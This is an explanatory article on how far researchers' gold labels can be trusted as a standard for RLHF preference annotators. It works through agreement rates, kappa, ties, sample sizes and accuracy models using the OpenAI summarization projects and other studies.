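# How reliable researchers' gold labels are as a standard for preference annotators

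## What gold labels are and how they are used with preference annotators

A gold label is the answer that a research team treats as correct when it trains or scores the people who label its data. Developers of language models use gold labels with preference annotators, also called labelers, who are paid to read a prompt and two or more responses and pick the best response. Developers use these judgments, called comparisons, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way to steer a language model toward the answers people want. A team can look up the correct label for a sum or a capital city. But there is usually nothing to look up for a question like "which of these two summaries is better?", so the researchers make the comparison themselves and use their own choice as the gold label.

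Take an invented example. A woman writes on an internet forum that her flatmate, an old friend, has brought home a dog without asking. Their lease bans pets, and the landlord inspects the flat next week. She has grown fond of the dog and does not want to lose the friendship. Should she tell the landlord before he comes? A labeler sees the post and two summaries of it:

- Summary A: "Flatmate got a dog without asking. Our lease bans pets and the landlord inspects next week. Should I tell him first?"
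- Summary B: "My flatmate, an old friend, got a dog without asking and I'm worried about our lease. I like the dog and don't want to fall out with her. What do I do?"

The labeler picks B because it describes the woman's predicament. A researcher has already picked A because the inspection and the question about the landlord are why she wrote. The researcher's choice is the gold label, so the labeler's answer counts as wrong.

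Developers mostly train on the labelers' choices, not on the gold labels. They use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts which response people prefer. The reward model gives each response a score, and when two scores differ by d, the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring response is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This is 50% when d is 0 and about 88% when d is 2. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made, so the labeler's vote for B raises B's score relative to A's. The developers then train the language model to write text that scores highly. The gold label for the dog post may never enter the reward model's training data, but it still influences the labelers' choices, because the researchers use it to decide who may label and to teach labelers what to prefer.

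### The process at OpenAI in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and an appendix describes how they managed their labelers. In an earlier OpenAI project, from 2019, labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and this mismatch showed in the finished models. For the new project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and closely monitored how often they agreed with the researchers.

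Stiennon and colleagues first made many comparisons themselves, hired a few labelers to make comparisons too, and discussed the disagreements. They then drafted instructions for a larger group of labelers.

In step 1, labelers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers. Gold labels therefore both teach and test labelers. The labeler who picked B for the dog post reads that the researchers picked A because of the inspection, and she will presumably look out for deadlines in the next post. Her choice also lowers her rate of agreement with the researchers.

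Step 2 produced most of the data. Before labelers saw a post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. Then they compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, so there was usually no second judgment to offset a labeler's habitual mistakes. However, about 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers could use in step 3 to measure how often labelers agreed and to show them the cases where they disagreed.

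In step 4 the researchers occasionally did the task again to measure each labeler's agreement with them. They also worked out, for each labeler, the confidence level above which her labels should match theirs 80% of the time on average. They tested reward models only on labels above that level when choosing between them, so the researchers' own choices influenced the selection of both the reward model and the staff. Throughout, they answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes went over disagreements with a labeler by video call, and they fired the worst performers.

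Stiennon and colleagues do not say how many researchers made the choice that a trainee saw. "Chosen by us" could mean that the team agreed on the choice or that one person made it alone, and the difference matters a good deal if researchers disagree.

Developers now use gold labels in much the same way to calibrate AI judges, which are language models that grade responses in place of people. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), these labels come from experts in a field, such as tenured scholars or journalists who have covered one beat for decades.

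### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. If a labeler and a researcher both judge 100 pairs of summaries and pick the same one in 80, their agreement is 80%. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement this way, ignoring how confident the labeler was and leaving out every comparison on which either person was indifferent. Leaving those out probably removes some of the most difficult comparisons and raises the figure a little.

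The trouble with raw agreement is that guessing earns a respectable-looking score. A labeler who flips a coin over two summaries will match the researcher half the time. Chance-corrected agreement rescales the figure so that guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*, write as

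κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed raw agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which the two people's agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most by which it could have. A negative kappa means that they agreed less often than expected by chance.

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* defines Pe, the agreement expected by chance, using how often each person chose each option. For each option, the two people's shares are multiplied together, and the products are then added up. If both people pick the left-hand summary half the time and the right-hand summary half the time, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Researchers in the 2020 project agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. With two balanced options, that gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46 (own arithmetic), a bit less than halfway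 from guessing to perfect agreement.

If two people each pick the best of four responses, and choose each position equally often, they will agree by chance 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two responses. The same 73% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.64 (own arithmetic). But if labelers rank the four responses and the team scores each of the six pairs separately, every pair has two possible outcomes, so guessing would again produce 50% agreement.

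### Measurement or stipulation

A team can do all these calculations without deciding whether the researcher's choice is a measurement or a stipulation. If it is a measurement, the researcher has tried to judge which summary of the dog post in fact serves readers better, and she may be wrong. If it is a stipulation, the developer wants summaries to include deadlines, and the researcher sets that requirement by choosing A. A stipulation cannot be mistaken in the way that a measurement can, but it can be unclear if nobody could work out from the choice of A what to do with the next post. It can also be inconsistent if, a week later, the same researcher chooses a summary of a visa post that leaves out the deadline.

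Showing the researcher the labeler's reason could reveal which it is. If she says she overlooked the friendship and switches to B, her gold label was an error. If she says she noticed the friendship and still wants the deadline, more facts about the post will not change her mind, and the labeler has learned something about the developer.

The 2020 project has elements of both stipulation and measurement. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as producing short summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", which reads like a stipulation. But they also explain that they were judging how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, and a researcher can be wrong about that. To check, one could give A to some people and B to others, none of whom had seen the post, ask them what was going on in the flat, and count the errors. So the researchers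 stipulated the criterion, but applying it to a pair of summaries was closer to measuring. Many researchers' gold labels are probably similar mixtures.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labelers may have. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, supply independent evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. Coyne takes testing labelers against the designers' gold labels as a clear sign of extension, and classifies the 2020 project that way. A designer who thinks that such a labeler got a comparison wrong has no reason not to overrule her. Coyne contrasts this with a 2022 project at the AI company Anthropic, where researchers did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw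 fit.

Coyne adds an exception. The designers may want to track some outside standard, in which case they should choose labelers who can track it rather than labelers who can guess what the designers think. If OpenAI wanted whatever summary best informs a reader, the labeler who picked B could be right and the gold label wrong by OpenAI's own criterion.

The extension picture has a weak spot, though, because researchers with a kappa of 0.46 among themselves may not share one set of preferences to extend. Coyne says that teams working on this model can treat the designers' preferences as relatively homogeneous and disagreement as noise. Some of the researchers' disagreement may well be noise, but teams would have to show that.

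### How disagreement reads under each aim

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that makers of natural language processing (NLP) datasets should choose an aim before collecting data. In prescriptive annotation, the makers write one belief into guidelines and ask labelers to apply it regardless of their own views. This suits a social media company that needs posts sorted by its content policy. In descriptive annotation, the makers ask labelers for their own views, so the dataset becomes a very detailed opinion survey.

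Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on hate speech. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the instructions differed between groups. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which applies the kappa formula to more than two people.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
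| Prescriptive: does the post meet the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control: the prescriptive question with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's raw agreement is almost the same as that of OpenAI's researchers, but its kappa is less than half of 0.46 because the labels were unevenly distributed. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 67% (own calculation), which would occur if about four in five labels fell into the same category. Raw agreement percentages from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

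Telling the control group that there are criteria and giving them a brief definition did not improve agreement; all of the improvement came from the detailed guidelines. This is good evidence that written rules can bring people into agreement, at least on a yes-or-no question about hate speech, but not that the rules were right, since twenty people who faithfully follow a bad guideline will also agree. Summary quality may also be harder to write rules for. The instructions that Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers list six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Those nearer the top generally matter more, but there are no fixed rules for weighing one against another, and labelers were to learn this "through practice and feedback". The researchers thus left part of the standard unwritten and used gold labels to convey it. The labeler who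 picked B could even cite the instructions in her defence, since B arguably has more of the essence of the dog post and A more of its purpose, and essence is higher on the list.

If two researchers disagree about whether A or B is better and the aim is prescriptive, Röttger and colleagues would treat the disagreement as a call to action, because either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. They have ordinary annotators in mind. When the researchers who disagree also wrote the guidelines, inadequate guidelines become the more likely explanation, since nobody knows the guidelines better. Until the team fixes them, it has no gold label for that comparison.

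If the aim is descriptive, the two researchers are just two more respondents, and their labels are not a standard for scoring other labelers. They may disagree because they value different things, which is what the survey is meant to capture, or because one of them was careless. Without a specified correct answer, it is hard to tell which. Röttger and colleagues hold that in this case agreement figures can show at best how subjective a task is, not how well anyone performs it.

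OpenAI wrote that researchers' labels are likely not an appropriate gold standard where people might disagree about how a model should behave, and that people from the affected groups should help to define good behavior and do the labeling. By contrast, it thought a good summary was fairly straightforward to define. Yet its researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons, while labelers agreed with researchers on 77%. With a pass mark of 75%, the average labeler would have passed, but the average researcher, graded against a colleague's labels, would have failed. A labeler who scores 70% on such a test may be careless, or may share the preferences of a researcher who didn't write the answer key, and the score alone doesn't show which.

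## Measuring how often researchers agree with each other

A team can find out how its own researchers would do on the test it sets for labelers by having two or more researchers label the same comparisons without seeing each other's answers, then counting how often they match. This takes fairly little work, but choices about the set-up can change the result by 20 points or more.

### Running an agreement study

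Suppose a team wants to know how far to trust the gold label for the dog post and thousands of others like it. It draws a few hundred comparisons at random from those that labelers will see in practice. At least two researchers each label every comparison, using the labelers' interface and guidelines, without knowing which model wrote which summary. The software shuffles the comparisons separately for each person and randomizes which summary appears on the left. Some labelers do the same comparisons. The team sets a rule for ties before looking at any answers, and it keeps the original answers even if it later changes a gold label.

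The researchers have to work separately because discussion raises agreement. In the 2020 OpenAI project, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. That figure doesn't show how often one researcher's gold label would match the label a colleague would have chosen alone. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for whether chatbots use what they remember about a person at the right moments, more usefully reports how often annotators agreed before anyone settled their differences.

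Shuffling which response appears on the left protects against people who favor whichever response they read first. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read responses while they compare them, found no sign of this habit (p = 0.59), so the precaution may be unnecessary, but it has no drawback. Shuffling also keeps "left" and "right" answers about equally common, which helps because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. In *PairPref*, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet their kappa was 0, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance.

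Agreement rates probably depend most on which pairs are compared. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions fitted an image better, and any two of them agreed 95% of the time on average, largely because one caption was often much worse. Comparisons between summaries can be just as easy or much harder. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites two pairs of summaries from the 2020 project's data, one that split the voters 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. A team could therefore get almost any agreement rate by choosing how many easy and hard pairs to include.

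How often the 2020 researchers agreed with each other depended heavily on the kind of pair. Stiennon and colleagues report about 80% agreement on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, and about 65% on the hardest, between two summaries that a single model generated with the randomness turned up. Developers can't simply avoid the hard comparisons, because much of the training data may consist of two outputs from the same model. Labelers and researchers also need to label the same comparisons, because labelers given the easy ones could look 15 points better than researchers given the hard ones even if they were no more reliable.

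Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. The annotators in *PairPref* read 400 situations and agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a remembered preference applied. When they had to select every acceptable reply in the same situations, they chose exactly the same set only 62.0% of the time. High agreement on a yes-or-no question therefore does not guarantee high agreement on which responses are acceptable.

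### What to do about ties

Some comparisons are near-tied, with responses so close in quality that competent people disagree about which is better. Stiennon and colleagues let people say they were indifferent and then left those comparisons out. Other teams count a tie as a separate answer, or give half a point when one person calls a tie and the other doesn't. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) offered no tie option, so that people had to express even slight preferences.

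The agreement rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public each judged 209 pairs of chatbot responses, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The two groups gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs and opposite answers on 4.5%, which leaves 25.5% where only one group called a tie. Counting only exact matches gives an agreement rate of 70%. Giving half a point for each one-sided tie raises it to 83%. If every pair that either group called a tie is dropped, the rate could be as high as 94%, depending on how many of the shared answers were ties (own arithmetic).

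People also differ in how readily they call a tie. Among the experts who compared visual designs for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one never did and another did on 25.7% of comparisons, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group's consensus. If the team drops ties, a researcher who calls many of them isn't scored on the hardest questions. Forcing a choice prevents this but records some arbitrary choices as preferences. It is probably best to let people mark ties, ask which option they would pick if forced, and publish the agreement rate both ways.

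It also helps to give each researcher some comparisons twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply only 68.0% of the time, and they were less consistent where their first preference had been slight. The figure may not transfer to researchers applying guidelines, because it comes from only 75 repeated comparisons by ordinary participants, who were saying which reply they would rather receive. But if a researcher picks A for the dog post on Monday and B on Thursday, a colleague who sticks to one answer can't match her both times. Without repeats, the team would mistake her inconsistency for a difference between people.

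### How many comparisons are enough

An agreement rate from a sample of comparisons will differ somewhat from the rate over the whole task. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. If two people agree on a share p of n comparisons, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 73% agreement on 100 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate would contain the true rate in about 95% of such studies. Here the range is about ±9 points, or 64% to 82%. With 500 comparisons it is about ±4 points, or 69% to 77% (own arithmetic). Halving the range takes four times as many comparisons.

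Detecting a difference between two rates takes even more comparisons. If labelers truly agree with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agree with each other 73% of the time, a team measuring the rates on separate samples would need roughly 1,800 comparisons for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (own arithmetic). It would probably need fewer if everyone labeled the same comparisons, because a confusing post would lower both rates.

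The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but often they aren't. Peng and colleagues made 600 pairs of screen designs from 100 prompts, six pairs to a prompt. If one prompt is vague, people may disagree about all six, so 600 pairs carry less information than 600 unrelated ones would. The remedy is to resample whole groups. *PairPref*, whose situations come in groups of two, drew groups at random, with replacement, until the new sample was as large as the original, then recalculated the agreement rate. It did this 5,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

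Labeling more comparisons does not make up for having too few researchers. If two people label 5,000 comparisons, their labels give a precise estimate of how often those two agree, but they can't show how often either would agree with a third colleague, who may have different ideas about deadlines and friendships.

### The 2019 project, where researchers agreed more

OpenAI's first attempt at training summarizers this way, in which labelers overrated average summaries, included a small agreement study. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labelers chose the best of four texts. In the sentiment task, they picked the most positive and happy continuation of a passage from a book. In the other task, they picked the best summary of a Reddit post. Five different labelers answered each query in a 5% subset. After data collection, the team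 sampled 100 of these shared queries for each task, and two of the researchers labeled each one.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

A margin of 5 points equals one standard error with 100 queries (own arithmetic), so the 95% ranges are about twice as wide as the margins in the table. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. On summaries, researchers matched each other 23 points more often than they matched labelers, about three times the standard error of the difference. On sentiment, the gap was 18 points, about two and a half times its standard error (own arithmetic).

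In their main text, however, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers. In the table, those are the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The table is more likely to be right, because it lists all three kinds of pair separately with margins of error, and Ziegler and colleagues could easily have copied the wrong row into the main text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats 38% and 46% as researcher–labeler rates. On summaries, the error overstates researcher–labeler agreement by 8 points and obscures that labelers agreed more with each other than with the researchers.

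That last pattern would make sense if the labelers shared a bias, meaning a standard that the researchers did not hold. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers quickly checked accuracy by seeing whether a summary copied the post word for word. Two labelers with that habit would often pick the same summary, and a researcher who wanted a good summary would often pick a different one. But the gap between 46% and 38% is only about one and a half standard errors (own arithmetic), and it is reversed on sentiment, so the table alone can't establish a shared bias.

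The way the project chose its labelers may also help explain the low rates. OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI and supplied instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected queries on which several of them agreed, and mixed these in with the real work to test everyone else. It only sometimes checked anyone against the researchers' gold labels, so the trusted labelers set most of the standard that freelancers had to meet. Labelers also had to return their work very quickly, which probably made the labels less accurate. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used in training.

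### The 2020 project, where labelers caught up

In the next project, the researchers trained and tested the labelers against their own choices. This time, labelers agreed with researchers more often (77% ± 2%) than researchers agreed with each other (73% ± 4%). Both figures come from comparisons between two summaries by the same model, a fairly small one with 1.3 billion parameters, trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues chose this subset because it had the most labels from researchers.

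The figures are too imprecise to show that the labelers had become better judges than the people who trained them. The margins are again one standard error, so the 95% ranges are about 73% to 81% for labelers with researchers and 65% to 81% for researchers with each other. The 4-point difference between the two rates has a 95% range of about −5 to +13 points (own arithmetic). The 4-point margin on the researchers' agreement with each other suggests a sample of only about 120 comparisons, which is small for such a well-known number.

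A larger sample might confirm the difference, but it wouldn't show that the labelers are better judges, because the researchers had selected and trained them for agreement. Suppose three researchers label the dog post. Two pick A because of the inspection, and the third picks B. Only one of the three possible pairs of researchers agrees, so the researchers' agreement rate on this post is 33%. A labeler who has inferred from earlier feedback that this team likes deadlines will pick A and match two of the three researchers, or 67%. Her higher rate shows only that she knows the team's preferences. That knowledge is useful to a developer who wants labelers to extend the team's judgment, but it doesn't establish whether A is the better summary.

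The 77% also comes from one subset of the data. Across all the reward model's training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers 73% ± 3% of the time, and they found the same rate on the comparisons they used for their main results. These rates can't be compared directly with the 73% agreement among researchers either, because the summaries were different.

People chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the raw rates are not comparable, but kappa allows a rough comparison if each position was equally likely to win. Kappa between researchers judging Reddit summaries was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Between labelers and researchers, it rose from 0.17 to 0.54 (own arithmetic). The two projects also differed in their models and in how they handled ties, which makes small changes hard to interpret but can't easily explain one this large.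 OpenAI's researchers seem to have disagreed with each other about as much as before, while the labelers came to agree with them much more.

### How far "no better than labelers" holds

A third project, the 2023 evaluation of LIMA, measured all three rates on the same 50 comparisons. LIMA is a language model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, and its developers compared its responses with those of other models. Two crowd workers agreed 82% of the time, a crowd worker and one of the paper's authors 81%, and two authors 78%. These figures include half a point when only one person called a tie, so they are probably higher than exact matching would give. With 50 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±11 points (own arithmetic), so the three rates are statistically indistinguishable. Here too, the developers had screened crowd workers with a test and kept those with the highest agreement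 scores.

As far as the small samples show, researchers in the 2020 project and in LIMA's agreed with each other no more than labelers agreed with them. In both cases, the developers had selected the labelers partly for agreement. In 2019, when the researchers had much less to do with the selection, they agreed with each other far more than with the labelers. Selection may explain the difference, but three projects that differ in so many other ways can't prove it. Still, because the 2020 labelers were selected partly for agreement, the figures from that project don't support the claim that researchers are no more consistent than crowd workers in general.

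### Rates with nothing to compare them to

Many projects report how often labelers agree with researchers but not how often researchers agree with each other. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to the crowdworkers' judgment, and found that the crowdworkers agreed with them about 63% of the time on some 320 examples. They call this poor compared with OpenAI's projects.

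The 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers was reported without a rate of agreement among the researchers themselves. If two researchers would have agreed on 65% of these examples, the crowdworkers matched a researcher nearly as well as another researcher would have, and the task was hard. If two researchers would have agreed on 80%, the crowdworkers either judged carelessly or had a different idea of what helpful and harmless mean. Having a second researcher label the same 320 examples would have given an estimate of the researchers' agreement rate to within about 5 percentage points.

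Bai and colleagues give two further reasons to treat the 63% figure with caution. They suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices, also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on many people's choices tends to average out individual mistakes, so some of the crowdworkers' disagreement with the researchers probably came from inconsistency rather than a different standard. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) misreports 63% as the rate at which Anthropic's annotators agreed among themselves.

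OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions using a web browser, also lacks a rate of agreement between researchers. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and had every labeler do them too. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a non-tie as half an agreement. These similar rates are mildly reassuring, since a strong bias that only the labelers shared would have made them agree with each other more. But without a rate for two researchers, we can't tell whether 74% was close to the best a labeler could have done.

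When a project hasn't measured how often its researchers agree with each other, a rate from another project is a poor substitute. The labelers who produced training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and OpenAI compared this with the 73% agreement among its researchers in 2020. But the researchers were choosing between summaries of Reddit posts, while the labelers were judging responses to a wide range of requests. Agreement varied so much between easy and hard summaries within a single project that the similarity of the two numbers could easily be a coincidence.

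### Agreement among experts

People with professional training don't necessarily agree more. Peng and colleagues recruited 20 designers, each with at least a year of professional experience designing interfaces, and showed them all the same 600 pairs of mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers preferred the same screen 62.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25, well below the 0.46 for OpenAI's researchers on summaries. Twenty designers form 190 pairs, so one unusual designer can't account for the low agreement.

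Part of the difference may come from how the studies handled ties. The designers had to choose one screen from each pair, and about three-quarters of their answers were a mild "better" rather than a "much better". If they could have skipped near-tied pairs, as the 2020 researchers could, they would presumably have agreed more often. The study also had no lay people judge the same screens, so we can't tell from it whether designers agree more than other people would.

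Comparisons seem to produce more agreement than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts judged designs by comparing them in pairs and by scoring them one at a time. The researchers then correlated each expert's ranking with the group's, where 1 means an identical order. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Experts used the scoring scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65, and comparisons leave less room for such differences. Agreeing with a group's consensus is easier than agreeing with one other person on every pair, so these correlations are not directly comparable with the 62.4% figure.

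An average over the whole task can also hide differences between types of item. In Peng and colleagues' study, designers agreed 72% of the time on forms, but only about 54 to 57% of the time on login screens, camera interfaces, media players and pages of terms. If one designer had set the gold labels, a second working independently would have disagreed with a little over a quarter of the labels for forms and nearly half of those for login screens.

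## Estimating researchers' and labelers' accuracy from their agreement rates

If one of two login screens is better, two designers who disagree about which one it is can't both be right. So how often designers disagree is evidence of how often they make mistakes, even if nobody knows which screens are better. But estimating accuracy from an agreement rate requires assumptions about how people make mistakes, and different assumptions can give very different estimates.

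### Two people and one right answer

The independent-error model uses the simplest assumptions. Each comparison has one better response. Each person picks it with a probability that is the same for every comparison, and each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's.

Suppose a researcher is right with probability p and a labeler with probability q. When there are only two responses, they agree if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Their agreement rate A is the sum:

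A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a tidier equation:

2A − 1 = 1 − 2p − 2q + 4pq = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left side is chance-corrected agreement, which equals Cohen's kappa if both options are equally common. The right side is the product of the two people's accuracies, each rescaled in the same way so that someone who guesses at random gets 0 and someone who is always right gets 1.

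Because the rescaled accuracies multiply, two good judges can agree less often than either is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a rescaled accuracy of 0.8, and someone who is right 80% of the time has 0.6. The product is 0.48, so they agree on 74% of comparisons (own arithmetic).

### Who was more accurate in 2020

One agreement rate can't determine two unknown accuracies, but if all researchers are equally accurate, the rate at which they agree with each other depends on only one unknown, their accuracy p. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time in 2020, so (2p − 1)² = 0.46, which makes 2p − 1 about 0.68 and p about 84%. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, so 0.54 = 0.68 × (2q − 1), where q is the labelers' accuracy. That makes q about 90% (own arithmetic), so by this estimate the labelers were more accurate than the researchers who set their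 gold labels.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 73% figure, which has a standard error of 4 points. The table shows how both estimates change across that figure's 95% range, with the labelers' agreement with researchers held at 77% (own arithmetic).

| Researchers agree with each other | Researchers are right | Labelers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 99% |
| 69% | 81% | 94% |
| 73% | 84% | 90% |
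| 77% | 87% | 87% |
| 81% | 89% | 84% |

A change of one standard error is enough to make the two groups' estimated accuracy equal. With agreement between labelers and researchers fixed at 77%, a higher estimate of researchers' accuracy also implies a lower estimate of labelers' accuracy.

The same figures can be used to estimate who is right when a labeler and a researcher disagree, as when the labeler picks B for the dog post and the researcher picks A. If labelers are right 90% of the time and researchers 84%, the labeler is right in about 63% of such disagreements. If researchers instead agree with each other 77% of the time, the two are equally likely to be right, and at 81% the labeler is right only 39% of the time (own arithmetic). A team that counts every such disagreement as the labeler's error assumes that the labeler is never right in these cases.

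The same problem arises in medical research. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a senior clinician's diagnosis as always accurate biases the estimated error rates of everyone else, though they say the assumption is sometimes tempting, at least when the comparison is with a junior student. In the 2020 project, a labeler who was wrong on 10% of comparisons would appear to be wrong on 23% when scored against one researcher.

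### Checking three rates against each other

Labelers' agreement with each other is a third rate, and it makes the model testable. Write RR for agreement between two researchers, LL for agreement between two labelers, and LR for agreement between a labeler and a researcher. If the model holds, 2·RR − 1 is the researchers' rescaled accuracy squared, 2·LL − 1 is the labelers' squared, and 2·LR − 1 is one times the other. Therefore

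(2·LR − 1)² = (2·RR − 1)(2·LL − 1)

In the data that trained the 2020 reward models, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. From these rates, the equation gives an estimated accuracy of 83% for labelers and 85% for researchers, and predicts that researchers would agree with each other on 74% of these comparisons (own arithmetic).

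The prediction is close to the measured 73%, but this is a weak test. The 73% comes from a narrower set of summaries, and changing the labeler–researcher rate by its standard error of 3 points in either direction gives predictions from 68% to 81%. Researchers and labelers are nearly equal here, which is also a reason to doubt the 6-point lead that labelers had in the narrower set.

A better test would use only that narrower set. Researchers agreed with each other on 73% of its comparisons and labelers agreed with researchers on 77%, so the model predicts that two labelers would agree on about 82% (own calculation). Stiennon and colleagues don't report the actual rate. If it were well above 82%, some of the labelers' agreement would probably come from a shared habit.

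A team that trusts the model can also use it to estimate a missing agreement rate. WebGPT's labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, which implies that researchers agreed with each other about 75% of the time (own arithmetic). But this is a poor substitute for having two researchers label the same 100 comparisons, because the team needs all three measured rates to test the model.

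### A shared bias in the 2019 data

The 2019 project measured all three rates on the same queries, but its labelers and researchers chose among four texts, so two people who both chose wrongly may still have disagreed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, worked out the equations for any number of options. They were studying how anthropologists can learn the facts of a culture from informants who know different amounts, when the anthropologists don't know the answers themselves.

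They suppose that a person knows the answer to a question with probability D, which they call competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among L options. The person is then right with probability D + (1 − D)/L. Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess and happen to coincide. Adding up these probabilities gives

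A = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

and therefore

(L·A − 1)/(L − 1) = D₁D₂

With two options, the left side becomes 2A − 1 and D becomes 2p − 1, as before. With four options, the left side is (4A − 1)/3. The three-rate check works the same way once we convert each rate with this formula.

Romney and colleagues' formula predicts the following rates for the 2019 project (own arithmetic).

| Task | Two researchers | Two labelers | Labeler and researcher, predicted | Labeler and researcher, observed |
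|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 62% | 38% | 47% | 44% ± 5 |
| Reddit summaries | 61% | 46% | 52% | 38% ± 5 |

The prediction for sentiment is well within the margin of error. For summaries, it is too high by about 14 points, or roughly two and a half standard errors once the prediction's own uncertainty is included. This is stronger evidence of a shared bias than the 8-point difference between the labelers' agreement with each other and with researchers, because it also accounts for how often the researchers agreed. With only 100 queries and two tasks to check, the gap could still be due to chance.

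We can't tell from the equation which group has the bias. Two researchers who designed the project together might well share tastes that nobody else has, which would produce the same shortfall. In this case, though, other evidence points to the labelers. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked accuracy by looking for copied text. They also had labelers compare the first three sentences of each post, copied word for word, with a human-written summary, and the labelers preferred the copied sentences for 97% of posts.

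The labelers may have preferred copied sentences because the instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and never mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues consider this explanation and conclude that it doesn't account for so strong a preference over human-written summaries. Also, the 100 queries in the agreement study all came from the original model, before the training that taught it to copy most of its sentences. The labelers would have had fewer chances to use their shortcut on those queries, so it may not explain the whole shortfall.

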